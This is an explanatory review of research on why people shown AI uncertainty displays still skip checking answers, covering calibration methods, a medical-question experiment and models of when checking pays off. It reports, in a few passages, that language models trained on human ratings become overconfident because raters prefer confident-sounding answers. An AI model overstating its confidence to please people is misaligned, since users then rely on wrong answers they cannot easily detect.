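# Why people told that an AI is uncertain still do not check its answers: trust and satisfaction with complete-looking responses

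## What trusting, relying on and checking an AI answer mean

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to generate new text. They answer most questions in full, confident sentences, and some of those answers are wrong. One proposed remedy is an uncertainty display, which is any sign of how likely an answer, or part of it, is to be wrong, such as a percentage, coloured words or a phrase like "I'm not sure". These displays are meant to prompt people to check an answer when the chance of error is high. Many people do, but others don't. When *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) asked people why they hadn't checked, the main reasons they gave were that they trusted the AI or that the answer seemed reliable and complete. Finding out whether these are the real causes requires distinguishing between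 trusting an answer, relying on it and checking it, which are easily confused in everyday speech.

One question in their experiment was whether the FDA, the US medicines regulator, has approved spironolactone for treating acne. The AI answered yes, in two fluent paragraphs about hormones, skin oil and the drug's "established role in dermatology". Below them were a red bar, the words "Uncertainty: 55.0%" and four links. A reader might notice the bar, decide that the explanation makes sense and click "yes" without opening a link. Her answer would be wrong, because doctors prescribe spironolactone for acne off-label, meaning for a use that the regulator has not approved. She could have seen this from the title of the third link, "Off-label use of spironolactone in acne".

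Her trust, if she had any, is an attitude, the expectation that the AI's answer will be right or useful. Her reliance is a behaviour, letting the AI's answer determine her own. Because she accepted an AI answer that was wrong, this was also overreliance. Checking, or verification, means comparing the answer with a source other than the AI, whether or not the comparison reveals an error. She would have checked the answer if she had opened the third link. Reading the uncertainty bar does not count as checking, nor does asking the chatbot "are you sure?"

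The remaining terms describe her response to the answer. Fluency is how easily she could read and understand it. Perceived completeness is her impression that it contained everything she needed, although it did not. Satisfaction is her judgement that the answer, or the experience of getting it, was good.

Her click does not show whether she trusted the AI. People may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of how researchers measure trust and reliance. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people also rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload. She may have doubted the answer but been short of time. If she did trust the AI, her trust may have been blind, meaning that it would not change with evidence about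 the particular answer, such as a warning that it is uncertain. To find out, we would need to know how she would have reacted if the bar had read 5%.

### From doubt to decision

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) describes the steps between receiving a dubious answer and making a decision. First, the user becomes sceptical, recognising that the answer may be inaccurate or need checking. She may then try to check it, and the check may or may not expose the error. Finally, what she found may or may not change how much she relies on the answer.

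People drop out at every point on this route. Some doubt an answer but do not check it. In a study by Liu and colleagues, which Blanchard and colleagues summarise, one habit that distinguished the heaviest overreliers was accepting misinformation despite hesitating over it. Others check but miss the error. One participant in the spironolactone experiment reported searching the web carefully and being very confident in the final answers, but got only half of them right. The questions were all yes-or-no and the AI was right on half of them, so tossing a coin or accepting every AI answer would have done as well on average. People can also avoid an error without checking, by rejecting an answer on a hunch.

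When Spatharioti and colleagues had people choose cars using either a language model or ordinary search, the language model users reported a more satisfying experience, even when their decisions were less accurate. Blanchard and colleagues conclude that neither satisfaction with an answer nor confidence in it is enough to show that people are relying on it appropriately. They also suggest that an explanation may make an answer "feel complete" without making it easier to evaluate. This fits the spironolactone paragraphs, because everything they say about hormones could be true and the drug could still lack approval.

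Blanchard and colleagues describe two possible triggers for scepticism. The woman might have noticed a problem in the answer itself, such as an inconsistency, an implausible claim or a conflict with something she already knew. A smooth text contains few such problems. She might also have known that AI systems make more errors in some kinds of content, such as numbers, citations or policy provisions, and so doubted a claim about regulatory approval however well it read. This second trigger is plausible but untested, since none of the studies in the review compared riskier with safer kinds of content.

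The review's table classifies 18 studies. All of them examine reliance, six also examine verification, two also examine scepticism, and ten examine reliance alone. Even when an experiment aims to make people sceptical, the researchers often infer scepticism from a drop in reliance instead of observing it.

This gap matters because the same drop can happen in different ways. A warning might lead people to look things up, or to reject more answers of all kinds, including good ones. Lowering trust also doesn't always reduce reliance. Spearing and colleagues, another team in the review, lowered people's general trust in AI as a source of information, yet specific false claims from an AI influenced those people as much as before. Anyone who explains a failure to check by saying "I trusted the AI" is making a claim about trust, the start of the route, where the evidence is weakest.

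### Where the percentage comes from

Villavicencio and colleagues got the 55% by prompting GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to give a confidence score for its own answer. Researchers call this verbalised or stated confidence. They can also compute a score from the model's word probabilities or from the agreement between repeated answers.

A language model builds text piece by piece, and at each step it computes a probability for every piece that could come next. A display can use these probabilities to colour improbable words red. Long words often consist of several pieces, so Villavicencio and colleagues averaged the logarithms of the pieces' probabilities, converted the average back into a probability and subtracted it from one to get the word's uncertainty. For a word whose three pieces had probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the uncertainty is 1 − (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.8)^(1/3), or about 29%.

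But a low probability for one wording of an answer does not necessarily mean the model is uncertain about the fact. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France by writing "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The three wordings split the probability, so each looks less certain than the answer they share. The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that longer answers also look less certain unless the probability score is corrected for length, because each extra word multiplies the score by another probability below one.

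Asking the model the same question repeatedly avoids the wording problem. Someone asks it ten times, for example, and a second program groups the answers that mean the same thing. If seven answers are Paris, two are Rome and one is Berlin, the confidence in Paris is 70%. A related measure, semantic entropy, uses the shares of all the groups. It is −Σ p ln p, where p is each group's share of the answers, so it is zero when all the answers agree and about 0.80 in this example. The method requires ten answers instead of one. It also measures consistency, which is not the same as truth. A model that had learned the false claim that spironolactone is approved for acne might repeat it all ten times and be scored as certain.

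A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the answers are right, so that 70% of answers with 70% confidence are correct. If fewer are correct, the score is overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues found that models fresh from their first training, on ordinary text, are well calibrated when confidence is measured by how often a model gives the same answer to a repeated question. They attribute this to the training, which penalises a model for giving low probability to the text that comes next. If a model is 70% confident on questions it gets right only 60% of the time, it could reduce its penalty by moving some probability away from its most likely answer, and training tends to make such easy improvements.

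Developers then train the model, by reinforcement learning, to follow instructions and give responses that people rate highly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that this training systematically breaks the model's calibration. A likely contributor, according to Ibrahim and colleagues, is that human raters often prefer confident-sounding responses whether or not they are correct. If so, some of the overconfidence that users face comes from training the model to give responses that satisfied the raters.

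Asking the model to state its confidence as a number helps only in part. According to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026), stated confidence can be better calibrated than word probabilities after this later training, but prompting alone does not consistently remove overconfidence. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) cites results suggesting that the numbers mimic how people express confidence in the training text and do not truly reflect the model's uncertainty, which may be one reason the overconfidence persists.

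How much an AI overstates its confidence now depends heavily on the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions. It scored each model by the average squared gap between its stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for right and 0 for wrong, so lower scores are better. A model that guessed at random among four options and stated 25% confidence each time would score 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. The two best scored 0.103, and one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was if anything underconfident.

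Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, found a similar divide on 41 questions about financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time, while Anthropic's Fable 5 was close to calibrated. The size of the gap between confidence and accuracy is uncertain because the automatic grader marked some correct answers wrong. Harder reasoning exposes weaknesses even in the better models. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that no model was well calibrated on a test of logical proofs, and that the closest were off by 12 or 13 percentage points on average.

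An uncertainty figure gives people a reason to check an answer, but it is a poor substitute for checking. Taken literally, the woman's 55% meant that the AI's yes-or-no answer was more likely wrong than right, so she should reverse it. That would have worked for spironolactone, but it would have failed on another question in the same experiment, whether the eye inflammation uveitis is a common symptom of ankylosing spondylitis, a form of arthritis. The AI correctly answered yes, with an uncertainty of 52%. A wrong answer about the side effects of a contraceptive pill had an uncertainty of only 42%.

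### Counting overreliance

Suppose Anna and Ben each ask an AI the same 100 yes-or-no questions, and it answers 80 correctly.

| | AI right, user accepts | AI right, user rejects | AI wrong, user accepts | AI wrong, user rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 78 | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Ben | 64 | 16 | 16 | 4 |

Anna and Ben both agree with the AI on 80 of the 100 questions. But overreliance concerns only the 20 questions the AI gets wrong. Anna accepts two of those wrong answers (10%) and Ben accepts 16 (80%). Anna ends up with 96 correct answers and Ben with 68, fewer than the 80 he would have got by accepting everything. A high rate of agreement therefore doesn't show whether someone overrelies on the AI, and it may mean little more than that the AI is usually right.

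Agreement also does not distinguish a person who followed the AI from one who already held the same view, as Ibrahim and colleagues stress. Ben may have already made the same mistake on ten of the 16 questions where he accepted a wrong answer from the AI. In that case, he gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one only six times. Researchers can find this out by asking for the person's own answer first, then showing the AI's answer and letting the person change theirs. Raees and Papangelis found this two-step procedure in 20 of the 22 studies they reviewed.

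The studies still differ in what they count. The traditional approach measures how often people end up with the AI's wrong answers, which for Ben is 16 out of 20. A stricter approach measures how often the AI led them there, so it leaves out the ten cases in which he and the AI began with the same mistake. Of the ten questions on which he started out right and the AI was wrong, he abandoned his answer on six, or 60%. Raees and Papangelis also give a formula that divides those six by all the cases in which he and the AI initially disagreed, including those where the AI was right, which would give a still lower figure. Percentages from different experiments therefore can't be compared without knowing their denominators.

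Neither count measures whether anyone checked. Anna may have looked up every doubtful answer, or she may already know the subject. A high overreliance rate also doesn't prove that a person was careless. Someone who accepts every answer from an AI that is right 99 times in 100 has an overreliance rate of 100%, but may still have used their time sensibly.

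## The experiment in which users gave these two reasons

Villavicencio and colleagues wanted participants who could follow a medical explanation but would not already know the answer. They asked for people with an undergraduate degree, some familiarity with data analysis, prior experience with language models and no medical job. They recruited 275 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and dropped 83 who failed the screening or attention checks. About half of the remaining 192 used a language model every day.

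Each participant answered eight yes-or-no medical questions in random order, with an AI answer shown for each. GPT-4o mini had written the answers in advance, so everyone read the same text. Four of the answers were wrong. The AI called spironolactone an approved acne drug and reversed the order of two FDA approvals for the drug dupilumab. It also answered that the allergy medicine Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine than the nasal spray Rhinocort, and that deep vein thrombosis, a type of blood clot, is a common side effect of the contraceptive pill Ocella. The researchers chose questions that most lay people could not answer from memory or with a quick search.

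Participants could easily check the AI's answers, since each came with links and a Google search panel beside it. After choosing yes or no, they rated their confidence in the AI's answer and in their own from 1 to 5. They also ticked whether they had used the AI's answer, the links, their own internet search or some combination. The software recorded clicks and searches. Most of these measures come from an earlier experiment on hedging phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Participants did not give their own answer before seeing the AI's, so the agreement figures do not isolate the AI's influence.

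The experiment ended with a survey that included an optional question about the links and the search panel. People who had used them could explain what motivated them, and people who had not could explain why. The two reasons come from the replies.

### The three displays

The researchers randomly assigned 48 people to each of four groups. One group saw the answers with no uncertainty display, and the other three saw the same answers with different displays.

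The first display was a single score, shown as the red bar and percentage from the spironolactone example. The second put red shading behind words, darker for less probable ones. Participants could hover over a word to see its exact figure or move a slider to highlight only the most uncertain words.

The third display was an argument map, a diagram of the answer's reasoning. A language model picked out each answer's central claim and arguments, and labeled each argument as supporting or attacking the claim. The map showed these as connected points, each with its own uncertainty percentage. Participants could explore it to see which steps were uncertain and how the steps combined.

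The method for calculating the percentages comes from *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification* (Freedman, Dejl and colleagues, 2024). A language model gives the claim a starting score, c, and each argument a strength between 0 and 1. In the paper's main experiments, a formula then combines the strengths of the supporting arguments, s₁, s₂ and so on, into a total S = 1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…. It combines the strengths of the attacking arguments into a total A in the same way. If S is larger, the claim's score rises to c + (1 − c)(S − A). If A is larger, it falls to c − c(A − S).

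Suppose a claim starts at 0.5, with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and one attacking argument of strength 0.6. Its score becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. If the model adds a second supporting argument of strength 0.5, the combined strength of the support, S, rises to 0.9 and the score rises to 0.65. The claim now looks more certain, although nobody has consulted a source. Freedman and colleagues use the language model both to write the arguments and to rate their strength, so a model that had learned a false claim about a drug could write several arguments for it and rate them all highly. The researchers hoped that people would use the map to find the most important arguments and check those by hand.

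The three displays therefore differ in how they calculate uncertainty and how they look, as well as in how finely they divide the answer. Villavicencio and colleagues defend this by arguing that real systems also need a different method for each level of detail. But an effect of the argument map could then come from the diagram, the arguments or the numbers.

The single score contained some useful information. The four wrong answers had uncertainties of 87%, 75%, 55% and 42%, while three of the right ones had 52%, 21% and 7%. Someone who reversed every answer that scored above 50% and accepted the rest, without opening a link, would have got at least five of the eight questions right, while the people who saw these scores averaged 4.9.

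### What the displays changed

The percentages in this table are shares of answers, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model.

| | No display | Single score | Coloured words | Argument map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI | 67.4% | 65.7% | 73.0% | 66.9% |
| Accepted the AI's answer when it was wrong | 51.7% | 55.1% | 57.3% | 51.9% |
| Final answer correct | 65.7% | 61.7% | 64.8% | 64.6% |
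| Said they used the AI's answer | 67.5% | 64.7% | 63.5% | 74.3% |
| Confidence in own answer (1 to 5) | 4.25 | 4.09 | 4.16 | 3.96 |

The argument map reduced checking the most. People with no display clicked a link on 55.7% of answers and searched on 34.2%, while people shown the map clicked on 31.8% and searched on 24.7%. The map group also said more often that they had used the AI's answer, but they agreed with it no more than the group with no display did. The other two displays did not measurably change clicking or searching.

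Coloured words raised people's agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. People accepted right answers more often (88.6%, up from 82.7%), but their acceptance of wrong answers rose by almost the same amount, so the gain and the loss cancelled out. The single score made people less confident in their own answers and had little other effect.

Accuracy did not differ reliably between the groups. The map group checked much less than the group with no display but answered about as accurately, so checking seems to have helped little on these questions. The questions were hard, and participants complained that some of the links were broken or irrelevant. The links may therefore have been less useful than the experiment's designers had hoped.

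The size of the drop in clicking is also uncertain, because the paper's figures do not match. The overall figure for the map group is 31.8%, but the text elsewhere gives 11.8% when the AI was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. An overall rate can't be higher than both of the rates that make it up. The paper's table instead gives 20.2% and 36.6%, which average 28.4%. The table also gives a margin of error for one group's link clicks that extends to 103.3%, which is impossible for a share of answers. The row may count individual clicks, or the statistical model may not have capped values at 100%. The figures for searching are more consistent and also show a drop, as do people's own reports of relying on the AI, so clicking probably did drop.

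Clicks and searches are imperfect records of checking. A person can open a link without reading it. In the group with no display, people said that their own internet search had informed roughly half of their answers, but the panel recorded searches on only about a third. Some people may have searched in another browser tab or exaggerated how much they searched.

### The 21 people who did not check

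Many participants did check, including people who saw no uncertainty display. They said they knew that AI makes mistakes, and several had caught it giving wrong answers. Others responded to the display. One person who saw the single score wrote that they had to "really dig" to check an answer when its uncertainty was about 50%. Another wanted to double-check when many words were red.

Villavicencio and colleagues also describe 21 people who saw an uncertainty display but did not check the answers, about 15% of everyone who saw a display. Twelve of them had the argument map, which is a quarter of the map group. Five had the single score and four had the coloured words.

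The researchers sorted these people's explanations into two groups, "blind trust" and satisfaction. The blind trust group included comments such as "I trusted the AI" and "AI was enough". The satisfaction group included "the provided information appeared reliable" and "the AI tool summarized all key information".

These comments are useful because they come from people who had just used the displays and were not given a list of reasons to choose from. But there are few comments, and the question was optional, so other people who never checked may have left no explanation. The paper does not report how many people gave each reason, so it is impossible to tell whether trust or satisfaction was more common. People also wrote their comments after all eight questions, so they may have been describing a general impression rather than their thoughts about any one answer. It is also doubtful how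 well people can report their own reasons.

The paper gives no matching count for the group with no display either. If a similar number of people in that group had failed to check and had given the same reasons, the comments would explain why some people don't check AI answers in general, but would reveal little about why a warning failed to change their minds. One participant wrote "I trusted the AI's explanations", but the paper quotes this among comments from all four groups.

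The study's setup also limits the finding. The participants were mostly graduates who used AI often, they were answering medical questions, and the tools for checking were in plain view. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these conditions may have made people more willing to check. In everyday use, with no search panel beside the answer, the share of people who don't check could be much higher, and their reasons could be different. Someone asking about a film might not care enough to look it up.

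The two categories also overlap. A person who says the information "appeared reliable" expects it to be right, which is trust in that answer. "AI was enough" could mean that the person trusted the AI, or that the answer seemed to contain everything she needed. Only the comment about "all key information" clearly describes perceived completeness. Another research team might have divided the comments differently.

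### Was the trust blind?

"Blind trust" is the researchers' phrase. The participant wrote only that she trusted the AI, and she might have had a good reason. If she saw the single score and accepted, without checking, the AI's correct answer that an adult who has never had chickenpox can't get shingles, her trust was a sensible response to the displayed uncertainty of 7%. If she also accepted the answer about dupilumab, at 87%, the display made no difference and her trust looks blind. If she rejected that answer because of its score, her trust was not blind, even though she never checked anything.

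Each person answered eight questions, so the recorded data could show which of these patterns the 21 non-checkers followed, but the published results average over whole groups. In the single-score group, people said they had used an internet search for 53.1% of the AI's wrong answers and 38.4% of its right ones. The wrong answers generally had higher uncertainty scores, so one would expect this difference if many people were paying attention to the score. In the group with no uncertainty display, the figures were 57.0% and 48.3%, a difference that could be due to chance.

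But people could tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent without a score. The group with no display rated its confidence in the AI at 4.20 out of 5 when the AI was right and 2.80 when it was wrong. Some had looked the answers up, and others may have noticed a weak argument. For example, an attentive reader could doubt the Benadryl answer without seeing a red bar, because it describes Rhinocort as a corticosteroid and Benadryl as an antihistamine but then concludes that Benadryl does not contain more antihistamine.

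Some people ignored the display for a reason that fits neither category. One wrote, "I did not understand how the certainty was determined". Others noticed that the scores did not always match the quality of the answers. A person who thinks the percentage is meaningless will not check more when it rises, whether or not she trusts the AI. She may be right, since models' stated confidence is often badly calibrated. Anyone who recorded only her clicks could not tell her behaviour from blind trust.

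### When the display replaces the check

With the argument map, people checked less but did not agree with the AI more. If they had just become more trusting, agreement should have risen too. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the map for "internal verification", meaning that they judged the answer by the arguments and percentages in the diagram and so felt less need to look elsewhere.

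The time people took is consistent with this. The map group opened fewer sources but did not finish measurably faster, so its members may have spent the saved time studying the map, which may have felt to them like checking. But a language model produced both the arguments and the percentages in the map, so it was not an outside source.

Examining the map could still have helped in some cases, because a person can spot a contradiction or a weak argument without leaving the page. But she can't tell from the page alone that a plausible statement is false. The Benadryl answer contains an objection to its own conclusion, in a paragraph beginning "However, one could argue", but then uses the objection to support the same wrong conclusion. A reader who sees an objection raised and answered may feel that someone has already considered both sides.

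*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an AI's explanation replaces the source. The researchers asked 162 people to judge facts that an AI had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. About 30% of the facts were wrong. One group could open the full article, another saw three relevant passages from it, and a third saw only an explanation by a second AI.

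People given the full article accepted 71.5% of the facts, close to the 70% that were right. Those given the passages accepted 64.7%, and those given the AI explanation accepted 86.5%. These averages imply that people caught roughly three quarters of the errors with the full article but only about 40% with the AI explanation. Yet the explanation group was just as confident in its judgements as the full-article group, and took little more than half as long.

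This is strong evidence that an AI explanation is a poor substitute for a source, but it does not show that people would choose the explanation over the source, because the explanation group could not open the article. Irons and colleagues had prompted the second AI to justify the extracted fact, so the explanations usually supported it, whereas the argument map included arguments against the claim. This difference may be why acceptance rose in their experiment but not with the map.

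Showing reasoning without such attacks can also raise agreement. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025) reports that people who had been told that an AI lacked a crucial piece of information agreed with it in 77.3% of cases when they saw no reasoning, 81.3% when they saw brief reasoning and 81.7% when they saw extensive reasoning. Longer reasoning had almost no additional effect, so the presence of an explanation may have mattered more than its length.

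People sometimes rely on a display even when they could check the source. Li, Appleby and colleagues observed 14 data specialists using an AI tool that turns questions into database queries (*The Role of Visualization in LLM-Assisted Knowledge Graph Systems*, 2025). The tool drew a diagram of each query and another of the steps the AI was taking. The researchers told all the participants that the tool's answers might be wrong, and the screen displayed caution icons.

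Seven of the 14 participants confirmed answers by following links to the underlying entries. Four accepted answers without trying to confirm them, and one of these said, "I don't really know whether it's right or not, but it says it is". Another participant thought the diagram of a query looked good and was certain the answer would be correct before the tool had run the query. A well-formed query can still return a wrong answer, and the diagrams misled some users, including experienced ones.

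Li and colleagues think the diagram of the AI's steps, which participants liked best, was probably the main cause of the misplaced trust. Their study had no group without diagrams, so some of these people might have trusted the tool just as much anyway. The study does show that an interface designed to help people find errors can give them reasons to stop looking.

If the argument map worked in a similar way, it partly caused the two reasons users gave. Villavicencio and colleagues attribute the comment that the AI tool summarised all the key information to someone in the map group. This person could have used "the AI tool" to mean the written answer, the map or both. A diagram with a claim in the middle and arguments for and against it around the edge looks like a complete review of the question. If the same person had been given only the red bar, they might have found the answer less complete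 and opened a link.

That would also help explain why 12 of the 21 non-checkers were in the map group. If people already had this trust or satisfaction before the experiment, random assignment should have spread it fairly evenly across the three displays. The split of 12, 5 and 4 suggests that the display may have influenced it, although with so few people, chance could explain much of the difference.

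The drop in checking has other possible explanations. Reading the map may have tired people, leaving them less energy to follow the links. People were also less confident in their own answers with the map (3.96) than with no display (4.25), which is odd if the map satisfied them. The attacking arguments may have unsettled many people while others found the map reassuring, or people may have felt less sure because they had not looked anything up.

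Trust could also result from not checking. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people who saw the AI explanation rated their trust in the first AI at 5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 for people with the full article. One interpretation the researchers offer is that people accepted more answers, concluded from this that the AI was accurate, and so trusted it more. Similarly, someone who accepted eight medical answers and never saw one contradicted might write "I trusted the AI" at the end, even if she began with no strong opinion and skipped the links for another reason.

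The paper by Villavicencio and colleagues contains conflicting results on whether the map increased trust. In their main analysis, average confidence in the AI's answers was 3.44 out of 5 with the map, the lowest of the four groups, though the differences between groups were small enough to be due to chance. In a later, exploratory analysis, it was 3.52 with the map, the highest of the four, and 3.24 with no display, the lowest. The researchers use the exploratory figures to argue that the map's "transparent reasoning" raised people's confidence in the AI.

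The paper's separate figures for right and wrong AI answers support the main analysis. With the map, confidence in the AI was 3.72 when it was right and 3.15 when it was wrong, an average of about 3.44, compared with 3.50 with no display. On these numbers, the map led people to check less without making them more confident in the AI's answers, so greater trust can't explain the drop in checking for the group as a whole.

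## Theory: when people should check, and why an answer can feel finished

Checking takes time and nobody can check everything, so skipping a check is a mistake only if the check would have been worth the effort. That depends on four quantities. Let p be the chance, as the user sees it, that the answer is wrong, and d the chance that a check would reveal the error. Let L be the loss she avoids by finding the error, and c the time or effort the check takes, both in the same unit, such as minutes.

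If she accepts the answer unchecked, her expected loss is p × L. If she checks, she pays c whatever happens, and she still suffers the loss when the answer is wrong and the check misses it. Her expected cost is then c + p × (1 − d) × L. Checking is the cheaper option when

p × d × L > c.

This assumes that a check never makes a right answer look wrong.

Suppose four people each ask an AI which of their city's offices renews passports. Checking the answer on the city's website takes four minutes. A wrong answer would waste an hour for three of them, but only ten minutes for Frank, who lives next door to the office the AI named. Eva has used the website before and found it badly out of date.

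| | Believed chance of error (p) | Chance a check reveals it (d) | Loss avoided (L) | Expected benefit of checking | Checks, at a cost of 4 minutes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clara trusts the AI | 5% | 80% | 60 min | 2.4 min | No |
| David doubts it | 40% | 80% | 60 min | 19.2 min | Yes |
| Eva doubts it but expects the check to fail | 40% | 10% | 60 min | 2.4 min | No |
| Frank doubts it but has little to lose | 40% | 80% | 10 min | 3.2 min | No |

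Clara and Eva have the same expected benefit from checking, although Eva's estimate of the chance that the AI is wrong is eight times Clara's. Neither checks, so their click records would look identical. If a researcher then surveyed Eva about why she hadn't checked, she might write that the answer seemed good enough, and the researcher could easily attribute her choice to satisfaction.

The rule also shows why a good uncertainty display can change so little. Dividing both sides by d × L gives the value of p above which each person should check, which is about 8% for David, 50% for Frank and 67% for Eva. Suppose all three think the chance of error is 10%, and a display raises their estimate to 55%. Only Frank changes what he does, because David would have checked anyway and Eva still won't check. Villavicencio and colleagues suspect that many of their participants were like David, already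 sceptical enough to check without a display.

Their yes-or-no questions also let people reverse an answer without checking it. If someone reverses an answer that she thinks is 87% likely to be wrong, a check would help only if the original answer was right, which she thinks is 13% likely. If checks were perfect, their benefit would be L multiplied by the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is greatest when p is 50%. The participant who really had to dig when the score was about 50% was therefore checking where a check is most useful, and a person who checked less at 87% than at 55% was not necessarily ignoring the score.

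### How long to check

*Delegation and Verification Under AI* (2026), a mathematical model of workers who hand tasks to an AI, assumes that a brief check catches obvious errors, but that catching deeper ones requires redoing the work, comparing outside sources or asking an expert. A plausible false claim in a well-written answer usually takes one of these more thorough checks to catch.

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates how long a sensible person would spend checking an answer. In this model, if the answer contains an error, the chance of finding it within t minutes is 1 − e^(−t/κ), where κ is the average time needed to find it. Lijo's example sets κ at 5 minutes, the loss from an undetected error at 600 minutes and the time to repair a detected one at 10 minutes, so finding an error saves 590 minutes. Checking is worthwhile only if the probability of an error, p, exceeds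 5/590, or about 0.85%. Above that, the best checking time is κ × ln(p/0.0085), which is about 12 minutes when 10% of answers are wrong and less than one minute when 1% are.

Misplaced trust is expensive in this model, and more so than misplaced doubt. A person who believes that errors are ten times rarer than they are saves about 12 minutes of work per task but loses 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A person who believes that errors are ten times more common than they are loses only 7. (The first figure applies when the true error rate is above about 8.5%.)

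Lijo tried this on an AI reviewer that checked figures in company briefs. When the reviewer was told that errors were ten times rarer than they really were, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs, up from none. But the reviewer was a program whose instructions stated the costs explicitly, so the result is not evidence about how people behave.

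The same pattern is harder to interpret in people. Lijo discusses an experiment in which consultants who used AI for a task it handled badly finished faster but made more mistakes than consultants without it. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have trusted it no more than it deserved but decided, like Frank, that an experiment wasn't worth a long check. Lijo concludes that the published data can't distinguish between these explanations, but an experiment that varied the stakes or told people the error rate could.

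### When trust is blind

In these terms, blind trust means that the user does not raise p even when the display gives her good reason to. Whether she checks is a separate question, because it also depends on d, L and c.

Whether a user has good reason to trust an answer depends on how informative the display is. Suppose an AI gets 20 of every 100 answers wrong, and a warning light turns red for 60% of the wrong answers and 15% of the right ones. The light then turns red for 12 wrong answers and 12 right ones, so a red answer has a 50% chance of being wrong. If a user knows these rates, sees a red light and still puts the chance of error at 20%, she is trusting the AI blindly. If the light instead turned red for 30% of both wrong and right answers, it would carry no information, and she would be correct to stay at 20%.

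Poor calibration is a weaker reason to ignore an uncertainty display. A score that is always 20 points too low is badly calibrated, but a higher score still means a greater chance of error. The scores in the medical experiment were imperfect but informative. Participants had good reason to distrust the exact percentages and less reason to treat 87% and 7% as the same, although they could hardly have learned from only eight answers that the scores were informative.

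Researchers could test for blind trust by showing similar people the same answer with different scores beside it, and asking each person how likely the answer is to be wrong. They would also need to ask how much people think the score reveals. If people who think the score is informative give the same estimates at 5% and 55%, their trust is blind. If people give the same estimates because they think the score is meaningless, they distrust the display.

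Villavicencio and colleagues did not run this test, but their participants rated their confidence in the AI from 1 to 5, and those ratings are a rough substitute for p. If people had used the displays well, the gap between their confidence in right answers and in wrong ones should have grown. It was 1.40 points with no display, 0.96 with the coloured words, 0.82 with the single score and 0.57 with the argument map. The researchers found no reliable interaction between correctness and type of display, so we can't conclude that displays made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but nothing here suggests that they made people better at it. Because people rated the answers after any checking they had done, we also can't tell whether the reason was blindness, distrust of the scores or neither.

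Trust can also start out reasonable and then drift. *Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) models how people combine what they are told about an AI's accuracy with what they see for themselves. The perceived reliability is (κρ + m)/(κ + n), where ρ is the stated accuracy, n is the number of answers whose correctness the user has learned, m is how many of those were right, and κ is the number of observed answers the user treats the statement as worth (Lijo uses the same letter for something else). Suppose a user is told that an AI is right 70% of the time and gives this the weight of ten answers. If she then sees 20 right answers in a row, her estimate rises to (7 + 20)/30, or 90%. Her p has reasonably fallen from 30% to 10%, given what she has seen.

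In Trattner's setting, people learn after every answer whether the AI was right. Most chatbot users don't, so the same arithmetic can raise their trust without good reason if they count an answer as right whenever nothing contradicts it.

In Trattner's model, people are more likely to check an answer when they are confident in their ability to evaluate evidence, and less likely when checking takes more effort. The model also implies that an experiment can't show the effect of lower perceived reliability (p) unless the stated error rate actually lowers it. Researchers who record clicks but never ask participants for p can't tell whether it did.

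### Is it fair to call people complacent?

Researchers who study pilots and plant operators have debated a similar question for decades, and the usual explanation is complacency. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire to measure it, most definitions have three parts: a person is monitoring an automated system, she checks it less often than she should, and her performance suffers because of this. Researchers have often not measured how frequently people checked, and recorded only whether they missed a failure or noticed it too late.

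In 2000, Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to calling operators complacent. They wrote that "to claim that behaviour is complacent is to blame the operator," when the fault may lie in the system's design (quoted by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance in *Complacency*). They argued that complacency means looking less often than the best possible monitor would, so nobody can prove it without first working out how often that monitor would look.

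An operator with several instruments to watch should look at the most reliable ones only occasionally. Suppose the best schedule has her check a particular gauge once every ten minutes, and a fault shows on it for two minutes. She will miss 80% of such faults even if she follows the schedule exactly.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* attempts to calculate ideal monitoring for a flight simulation, and applies the model to data from earlier experiments. People whose automation was constantly and highly reliable monitored less efficiently than the model's ideal. But they became more efficient over time, whereas growing complacency should have made them less efficient, so complacency was a poor explanation for the shortfall.

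The evidence for complacency goes beyond missed alarms, though. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and found that complacency appears when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. The review linked complacency to automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation instead of looking for information oneself. The woman who accepted the false answer about spironolactone made a commission error, which means following wrong advice. An omission error is failing to act because the system raised no alarm.

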